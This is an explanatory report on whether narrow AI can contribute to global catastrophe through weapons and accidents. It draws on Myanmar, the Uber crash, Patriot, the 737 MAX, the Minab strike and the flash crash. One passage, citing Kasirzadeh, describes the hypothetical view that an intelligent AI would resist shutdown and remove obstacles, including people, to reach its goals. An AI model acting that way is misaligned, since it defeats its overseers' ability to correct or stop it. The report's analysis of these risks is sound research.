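# Catastrophic risk from narrow AI through weapons and accidents, compared with nuclear technology

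## What narrow AI is and what counts as a catastrophe

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software that performs well in one domain but cannot carry that ability over to most others. Hospitals, banks, advertisers and armies already use it. Most public argument about AI and disaster concerns machines that would match or outdo people at nearly everything. Less has been written about whether specialised systems could also contribute to deaths on a very large scale, either because people use them as weapons or because they fail. Nuclear technology is the natural comparison because it carries risks from both weapons and accidents, and governments have spent eighty years trying to manage them.

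### Narrow and general-purpose AI

A target-recognition model, one example of narrow AI, takes in pictures from, say, a drone's camera and returns labels such as "truck" or "artillery piece", each with a confidence score. It is trained on many images that people have labelled. A protein-design model takes a wanted shape or function and returns a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold accordingly. A trading algorithm reads prices and issues orders to buy or sell within a fraction of a second. None of these systems can do another's work. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), after even a small change of setting, people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system to restore its performance.

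General-purpose AI includes the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the work of 96 experts, including nominees of 30 countries, applies the term to any model that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stricter term, which usually means AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

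An AI system can be more or less narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a widely used scheme that scores a system's skill separately from its generality. The scheme classes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go player in 2016, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because it plays better than 99 percent of skilled adults but plays only Go. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to sorting all systems into "narrow" or "general" and proposed five levels of generality instead.

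Protein models show why the objection matters. The two-way scheme lists protein structure prediction as a narrow ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to related jobs like finding where a small molecule will bind. Both classifications are defensible, but such models count as narrow AI from here on because all those jobs lie within molecular biology and the models cannot drive a car or draft a contract.

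The boundary has also blurred because general-purpose models can now operate specialised ones. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes a biologist asking an agent, meaning a language model equipped to carry out multistep tasks, which genes respond to a drug. The agent plans the analysis, writes and runs code, calls a specialised biological model, checks the results and consults the biologist when a decision is needed. Language models can operate protein-design tools in the same way. The specialised tool still supplies the domain skill, but the agent probably reduces the skill the user needs.

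Many trading algorithms follow rules that programmers wrote by hand, as did the missile-warning computers of the Cold War. Modern AI models instead learn from examples, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until their outputs improve. Weapons have never fit neatly into these two groups. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI, place them on a spectrum from automatic to autonomous, and point out that navies used torpedoes that homed in on sound during the Second World War. Much of the record of serious failure comes from rule-based machines, and this report uses those cases as evidence, always with the label "rule-based". They are good evidence of how people come to rely on a machine and of how an automatic action can happen too fast for people to stop it, but weaker evidence about learned models, whose mistakes engineers usually cannot trace to a faulty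 line of code.

### Why great harm does not require generality

A specialised system can do great harm if it is highly capable in a dangerous domain, its output can lead to a physical effect, and it operates on a large enough scale. AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at a board game, and it meets neither of the other conditions. In target recognition, the weapon carrying the model produces the physical effect, and the number of weapons determines the scale. A protein-design model outputs only a string of letters, so people would have to make the protein in a laboratory before it could injure anyone. A trading algorithm can act across whole markets in seconds, but it causes physical harm only through the slower effects of an economic crisis.

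An example from biology shows that general intelligence is not, in principle, necessary to cause a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), note that a virus can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. It only has to get past the immune system, which they call "a domain-specific problem". They therefore look for the smallest sets of abilities that could be enough for disaster, rather than starting from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field.

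The analogy is limited because a virus copies itself and a target-recognition model does not. Of the abilities that Critch and Krueger list, only fast self-replication looks narrow. The others are outdoing the world's best scientists at research and manipulating whole nations. So they drop generality as a requirement but don't identify an existing narrow system that meets the other requirements.

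In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger sorted several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by whose action or failure causes the disaster. Two rows of their scheme concern narrow AI, one for systems that existed when they wrote and the other for "robotic brains", their name for the next generation of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, home robots and autonomous military drones.

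| Source of the danger | Narrow AI of 2018 | "Robotic brains" |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robotic army |
| Human terror | AI in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of killer drones |
| People taking a risk for gain | Decisive strategic advantage for one side | Early adoption of untested AI |
| Errors and bugs in the AI | (none) | Ransomware that improves itself |
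| Interaction of many agents | Mass unemployment | An economy that no longer needs people |
| AI as a mere tool | Progress in other weapons of mass destruction | A super-addictive drug |
| Absence of more capable AI | (none) | Other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled |

Turchin and Denkenberger left the columns about AI with harmful or badly chosen goals of its own blank in both rows. They say narrow AI depends mainly on people, so they doubt that methods for controlling a superintelligence would help with it. Safety work on narrow AI therefore has to deal with operators, owners, attackers and the machinery around the model.

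The entries in the table are very uneven. Mass unemployment is a grave social harm, but it is hard to see how it would kill millions within a few years, and self-improving ransomware remains speculative. The two researchers assigned no probabilities and left the scenarios' relative likelihood to later work, so their table is best read as a list of risks to investigate.

Turchin and Denkenberger also judged that a computer virus with some narrow AI built in would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe if it affected only one domain, such as civilian infrastructure or military robots. Many such viruses at once might cause one, as might a single virus that could adapt itself to nearly all computers. This judgement covers only these viruses, not every use of narrow AI. Because they reserve the word "catastrophe" for human extinction or the end of civilisation, a disaster in one domain could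 kill millions and still fall far short of their standard.

### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. The most cited figure comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Baum's (2009) review of the book gives their definition as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars in damage. The original wording, which Maas and colleagues quote, is looser. Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify and that one with 10 million would, which leaves the threshold somewhere within a thousandfold range.

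Maas and colleagues chose a threshold inside that gap. They count an event, or a series of directly connected events, as a global catastrophe if it kills at least one million people within anything from minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. Because of the condition about regions, a war that killed a million people in one country would not count, though it would be an enormous crime. They had reason to be exact about military AI, because a plausible disaster with AI weapons might kill hundreds of thousands or a few million people, whereas the death toll of an asteroid strike would pass any of the thresholds. "Global catastrophe" has their meaning in the rest of this report.

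Other authors use different thresholds for catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues concede that these outcomes may not be equally severe, so a high probability of catastrophe in their survey does not necessarily mean that the experts expected mass death.

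The threshold for what counts as a catastrophe has a large effect on probability estimates. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe could mean 800 million deaths. The tournaments produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, while Saeri and colleagues' panel put each of its 24 AI risks above 5 percent over nearly the same period. Some of the difference may be due to who was answering, but the two groups were also answering very different questions.

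### Causing a catastrophe and making one more likely

A narrow AI system might cause a catastrophe directly, for example through weapons that choose their own targets and kill people. It might also make a catastrophe by other means more likely. Faulty software in a warning system could help start a war, even though the software itself kills nobody. Maas and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether military AI could "constitute or contribute to" a global catastrophe.

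Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, examine how AI could contribute to a catastrophe. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, which is something that may not itself threaten humanity's future but makes an existential disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. They argue that a race to develop AI could act in the same way by discouraging international cooperation and rewarding those who skip safety precautions, neither of which requires AGI.

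A contributory effect can be large even if it raises the probability of a catastrophe only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war that would kill 100 million people has a 1 percent chance of breaking out in a given year, and that an AI system that injures no one directly raises the chance to 1.1 percent. The expected number of deaths for that year rises by 100,000.

Claims of this kind are also much harder to test than claims about direct harm. Testing them requires estimating the danger with and without the AI system, and the system could reduce the danger, since better sensors or analysis might prevent a war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a good case that causal pathways from present-day AI to extreme risks exist, but they leave open how much these pathways add to the risk and say they did not try to assess the net effect.

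Harm from both weapons and accidents can be direct or contributory. Misuse or a malfunction can kill people directly, or it can destabilise a rivalry between states. Researchers on AI governance add structural risk, in which a system works as intended and nobody misuses it, but its presence makes the wider situation worse. A sensor that made one country's nuclear forces easy to find could have that effect.

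### Nuclear terms

Several of the contributory routes run through nuclear weapons, and a few terms are necessary to follow them.

- **Deterrence** is the prevention of an attack by the threat of retaliation so costly that the attack is not worth making.
- **Second-strike capability** is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on it, and states protect it largely by hiding some of their weapons, above all in submarines.
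- **NC3** stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry launch orders.
- **Fissile material** is the enriched uranium or plutonium without which nobody can build a nuclear weapon. Making it takes large and specialised plant.

### Whether narrow AI belongs among the extreme risks

Many researchers who study the worst outcomes of AI would exclude narrow systems. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an AI system might be a major source of existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or permanent ruin, only if it has the broad understanding that lets people carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. The paper concludes that the systems of 2022 were not a major source of such risk because they lacked this understanding.

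A related reason is that an AI that anticipates being switched off might resist. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes what she calls the conventional view, that a sufficiently intelligent system could have almost any goal and would tend to preserve itself and remove obstacles, including people, to reach it. A faulty targeting model, by contrast, does nothing to stop a technician from unplugging it.

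Policy proposals and expert surveys often share this focus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The question assumed AI that outperforms people at every task, so the figure does not measure the danger from narrow AI.

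Major scientific reviews also leave out narrow AI, but for a different reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* places narrow systems such as self-driving cars outside its scope. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 did the same, on the grounds that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and its risks were less well understood. It added that narrow AI can pose significant risks and that other forums deal with autonomous weapons. These exclusions reflect a division of labour and don't imply that narrow AI is safe.

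Kasirzadeh, by contrast, argues that an existential disaster could also build up gradually, as smaller harms from AI accumulate and weaken institutions until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She also observes that the conventional picture of a sudden disaster would apply equally to a narrow system with extremely dangerous and uncontrollable abilities, and says she ties it to AGI or superintelligence because influential researchers and laboratories do. Kaj Sotala, who writes on long-term AI risk, holds in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that the abilities crucial for catastrophe could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence. In a 2018 summary of that work, Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to threaten society with catastrophe, a lower standard than the power to take over the world. Chin cites the view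 that resources should go to the risks of "savant software" ahead of those of a hypothetical superintelligence.

Much of this dispute depends on how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. If the threshold is extinction, those who say catastrophe requires general AI have the better case. Survivors of a disaster can disconnect machines, isolate themselves and change their defences, and a specialised system has little capacity to respond unless people keep redirecting it. Kasirzadeh's slow route avoids that objection, but it is difficult to check because it doesn't include a level of accumulated damage at which collapse would follow. The case for requiring general AI is much weaker at a threshold of one million deaths, since the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people through a virus that could not plan or understand anything.

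## How a single specialised system causes an accident

Before a specialised system physically harms anyone, its makers set a goal and train it on data, it produces an output, and somebody acts on that output. For example, the makers of a target-recognition model for a drone's camera might train it to label as many pictures correctly as possible. The training would then penalise confusing an ambulance with a truck no more than confusing a truck with a van, even though the first mistake could get the people in the ambulance killed. If the training pictures show vehicles only in a dry summer, the model will probably be less accurate in snow, and the screen may show no warning of this.

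An image recognition system might label an object "truck" with a score of 94 percent. People easily read that as a 94 percent chance that the label is right, but scores are often unreliable for objects unlike anything in the training pictures. The operator may have confirmed several hundred correct labels that week and have a few seconds to check this one. If the operator accepts a wrong label and a missile is launched, the mistake can't be undone.

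An error can also stop at any of these steps. An alert operator can reject a wrong label, and if the drone is unarmed, the same label only wastes a flight. Serious accidents therefore usually involve failures at several steps, and naming a single cause is partly a choice about which failure to emphasise.

### Facebook's ranking system in Myanmar

Objective misspecification means giving a system a measurable goal that differs from what its makers want. Facebook's news feed is a standard example. A learned model predicts how likely each user is to click on, comment on or share each post, and the feed puts the highest-scoring posts near the top. Engagement is easy to count, but it partly tracks what makes people angry as well as what they enjoy. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Opinio Juris, 2018) cites reports that posts playing on anger, fear and tribalism did better on Facebook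 and became more visible. A model can favour such posts without any concept of ethnicity or violence.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018) describes an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths as conservative. Nearly 725,000 people had fled to Bangladesh by August 2018.

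The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had already told the Council that social media played a "determining role" in the conflict, as Time reported. In the full report, the investigators more cautiously called that role significant and described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate, in a country where most users treated it as the whole internet. They judged the company's response slow and ineffective. They did not determine how far posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent examination of that question.

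*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined posts on 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. It found that the army was behind dozens of seemingly unrelated pages and used them in a "systematic and coordinated" way to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified incitement. It quoted a 2019 internal Facebook document in which an employee wrote that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform.

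Facebook admitted in August 2018 that it had been "too slow" to respond to incitement, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *U.N. Calls for Myanmar Generals to Be Tried for Genocide*. It removed the army chief's account along with other military pages, and said that November that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. Both admissions were about moderation, meaning how quickly staff found and deleted posts. Facebook did not concede that the ranking did harm, and the writer at Opinio Juris objected that deleting accounts could not be enough while the algorithms kept promoting hateful content.

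It is hard to separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of the people who used it. The army had driven out roughly 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed, and the soldiers who burned villages in 2017 were acting under orders, not in response to a news feed. Ranking could have shown the army's propaganda to more people, and so increased civilian participation and public tolerance of the violence. Measuring that would require comparing the ranked feed with an alternative, such as a chronological one, in Myanmar in 2017, and Facebook has published no such comparison. Facebook's much-criticised change to favour comments and shares among friends cannot explain what happened in 2017, because it dates from January 2018, after the worst of the killing. Most likely, human incitement was the main cause and ranking added to it by an unknown amount.

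Myanmar is also not a clear case of misspecification. Facebook sold advertising, so it wanted engagement, and the model delivered it. The company presumably also wanted to avoid helping an army incite ethnic killing, but a count of clicks and comments leaves that out.

### The Uber test car in Arizona

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo on the night of 18 March 2018 when the car, travelling at about 45 mph, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

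| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; outside the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
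| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds, gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | (no change) | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the board's investigators, who wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

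The car still had room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 160 feet away. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which implies a stopping distance of a little over 70 feet from its speed at the time. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it had barely more than that distance left. The car then held off braking for another second, as Uber's engineers had programmed it to do in an emergency because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It did not warn its operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

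Uber was relying on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to react. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one, rarely checked its recordings of operators, and disabled Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

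The unfamiliar situation and the unstable classifications fit distribution shift well, but explicit engineering decisions made them lethal, above all the decisions to discard an object's history and to pause for one second. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, which made the system less dependent on recognising everything correctly. Narrow systems will always meet things their makers did not foresee, so how they behave when their classifications are unstable matters as much as their accuracy.

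### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The rule-based Patriot air defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Tornado's descent towards its base in Kuwait matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Programmers had made those criteria very broad to cover such missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was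 likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing. The Patriot battery lacked codes for a backup check, and much of its communications gear was still in transit from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust Patriot.

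After that accident, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would double-check before any shot. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, only the standby setting had been preventing a launch. Once the order lifted it, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit the F-18.

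Only the Tornado case is strictly automation bias. In the F-18 case, the officer did not know, or had forgotten, what mode the batteries were in.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, explained why such errors were likely. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were two of Patriot's eleven engagements, the 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When real threats are rare, even a tiny rate of false identification can account for a large share of the shots fired, and a crew trained to trust the machine has no reason to expect so many of its targets to be friendly.

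Hawley had warned the army about automatic mode in 1992. He attributes the failure to people's difficulty in watching a machine that is nearly always right, rather than to careless soldiers. Sustained attention is hard work, he argues, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators who only monitor also lose track of the situation and gradually lose the skills they would need to take over. Automation can therefore increase the training a job requires, yet the army shortened training and used less experienced crews after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew makes a supervised system fully automatic in practice.

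Hawley's account partly vindicates his own warnings, but the Defense Science Board also found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had taught operators to trust its software. Hawley does not want to abolish automatic modes. A crew could not handle a large missile attack by hand, and the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Hawley says people supervise dangerous technology reliably in air traffic control and on nuclear submarines, through long experience and constant suspicion that something is wrong. The army improved its procedures after 2003, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades when events did not follow the script.

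### The Boeing 737 MAX

Operators who distrust an automated system can still fail to prevent an accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a rule-based function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

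On the Indonesian flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly brought it back up without knowing the cause. The previous day, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that MCAS controlled, and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS from a bulletin Boeing issued after the first crash. They switched off the motor too, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the controls by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

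Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds. American safety investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The pilots had to diagnose a hidden function close to the ground, amid warnings about speed and altitude. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing added a comparison between the two sensors, which removes much of the danger without relying on the crew, whose vigilance would not have solved the problem.

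### Evidence on human oversight from 2025 and 2026

The gravest recent case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association puts the deaths at more than 170, mostly pupils. Other counts start at about 150. According to Klare, the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System software to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven is only partly narrow AI, since it combines data from many sources and draws on large language models.

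The underlying mistake was an outdated record of a military site. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of American reporting, commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database.

People familiar with the strike disagree about how much AI contributed to it. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed outdated data and the people responsible for it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN in July that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting platform contained alerts.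 In September, however, Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Officials said that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

If staff overrode alerts they saw, haste was the main problem. If the software raised no alert and they assumed somebody had checked the data, the problem was automation bias. Both may have happened at different stages, and the Pentagon has not released its review. Either way, a system that compresses hours or days of planning into minutes leaves less time for people to notice a playground.

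US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Narrow AI can be good at comparing new satellite images with old ones, but using it for this could strengthen the belief that the software will catch whatever people miss.

People also still fail to supervise older automated systems effectively. *Five minutes of chaos* (Hope Hodge Seck, 2025) reports that US Navy investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment after a warship shot down one of the navy's own jets in December 2024. Hawley found similar problems at the Patriot batteries two decades earlier.

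*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that by the time a weapon reaches its users, its designers have largely determined whether oversight can work. It calls for the military to certify systems before awarding contracts. The Uber and Boeing cases support the claim about designers. But those cases and Minab can't show how often human oversight succeeds, because investigators study the errors that got through and few people record the ones an operator caught.

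### How far these cases are from a global catastrophe

All of these cases fall far short of the threshold of a million deaths across several regions. The Uber crash killed one person and the Patriot shootdowns killed three. The 737 MAX toll is roughly a three-thousandth of the threshold, and the Minab toll about a six-thousandth. Even if the ranking system were responsible for all 10,000 Rohingya deaths, which it is not, the toll would be a hundredth of the threshold and confined to one region. The wider record also consists mostly of smaller harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, and classes them as individual and local.

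Putting the same fault in many machines would raise the death toll, but by a limited amount. About 390 MAX aircraft were in service in March 2019. If every one had crashed with 190 people aboard, about 74,000 people would have died. The crashes would have had to happen almost simultaneously, because regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second accident. A shared software update or a condition that every copy meets at once could cause simultaneous failures, but a million deaths would also require each failure to kill far more people than an airliner carries.

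A single error could kill that many people only if the system directed something powerful enough to do so. A false track led a Patriot battery to launch one missile at one jet. The same kind of error in a nuclear warning system could contribute to a decision to launch hundreds. The model would not need to be more capable to cause this greater harm, and the main thing to examine would be the safeguards between its output and the weapons.

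*Catalyzing Crisis*, a June 2024 primer from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, treated this dependence on where people install AI as central. It judged that modern AI did not yet directly alter catastrophic risks to a significant degree, partly because the use of AI in high-risk domains was still largely at an early stage. That reason has weakened, at least for targeting, now that the Pentagon has used Maven throughout a major air campaign.

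A system could also contribute to deaths on a large scale by influencing many people over months, as Facebook's did. Regulators then have no wreckage to examine and no obvious moment to intervene. By March 2018, when the UN investigators publicly criticised Facebook's role, more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled, according to The Independent.

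## How failures and malicious code spread between connected systems

A faulty targeting model or flight-control function harms the people within reach of the machine it controls. The harm can spread much further when machines trade with one another, draw on the same power grid or run the same software. The fault may pass from one machine to the next, or appear in all of them at once because they share a component.

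### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of how small faults become large ones. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control-room light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. A stuck valve and a badly designed light are ordinary faults, but nobody had planned for the combination.

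Perrow traced such accidents to two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not intend and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if its parts are connected so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely stops teaching in another. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how it can fail. Reactors, chemical plants and nuclear weapons systems have both properties, and Perrow called serious accidents in them "normal", meaning that they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

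If Perrow was right, adding safety devices can reduce accidents only so far, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control and drilled responses. He doubted that any organisation could provide both, and recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

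Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations did provide both. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a deck crowded with fuel and bombs. They wrote in a 1987 article that rank governs routine work on a carrier, but that even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations on seeing a danger. They credited the low accident rate to this flexibility, constant training and overlapping checks. Hawley's praise for air traffic control and nuclear submarines, in his work on Patriot, belongs to the same school of thought.

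The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the US nuclear arsenal because it had no record of accidental detonation or accidental war, so the Berkeley group's theory ought to do well there. Military records showed many more close calls than the public knew about. In one, a nuclear-armed bomber crashed in January 1968 on the sea ice a few miles from the early-warning radar base at Thule, in Greenland. The air force had kept the bomber circling nearby so that its crew could report whether the base still existed if communications failed. Had the bomber hit the base, or had one of its bombs exploded, this safeguard could have caused a false alarm, because commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, as they would in a Soviet attack.

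Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He added a political reason: military organisations protected their reputations by explaining away near misses, so they learned less from them than the Berkeley group expected. The debate continued because near misses are ambiguous evidence, showing both that something went wrong and that something stopped it. La Porte objected that his group had never promised freedom from accidents and that the two theories complemented each other. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, complained in 1999 that Perrow had given no way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it too easy to find both after an accident.

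Hopkins's complaint is fair, and the theory is more useful for finding weak points than for predicting how often accidents will happen. The high-reliability findings also depend on people having time to act, as a sailor does when stopping a landing on an aircraft carrier. People can't intervene in time when two computers trade with each other in milliseconds.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value within minutes and regained most of it almost as quickly. The trading algorithms involved were mostly rule-based. The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets.

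Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set it to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

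High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and resell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began selling them, largely to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund had in effect used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, but for those few minutes trading among the high-frequency firms inflated it.

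Other traders bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. CFTC commissioner Chilton said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit and that disruption was widespread "within minutes".

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause. The contract reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points, or about 4 percent, in the next three minutes. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was climbing, which suggests that feedback between the programs did more damage than the size of the order.

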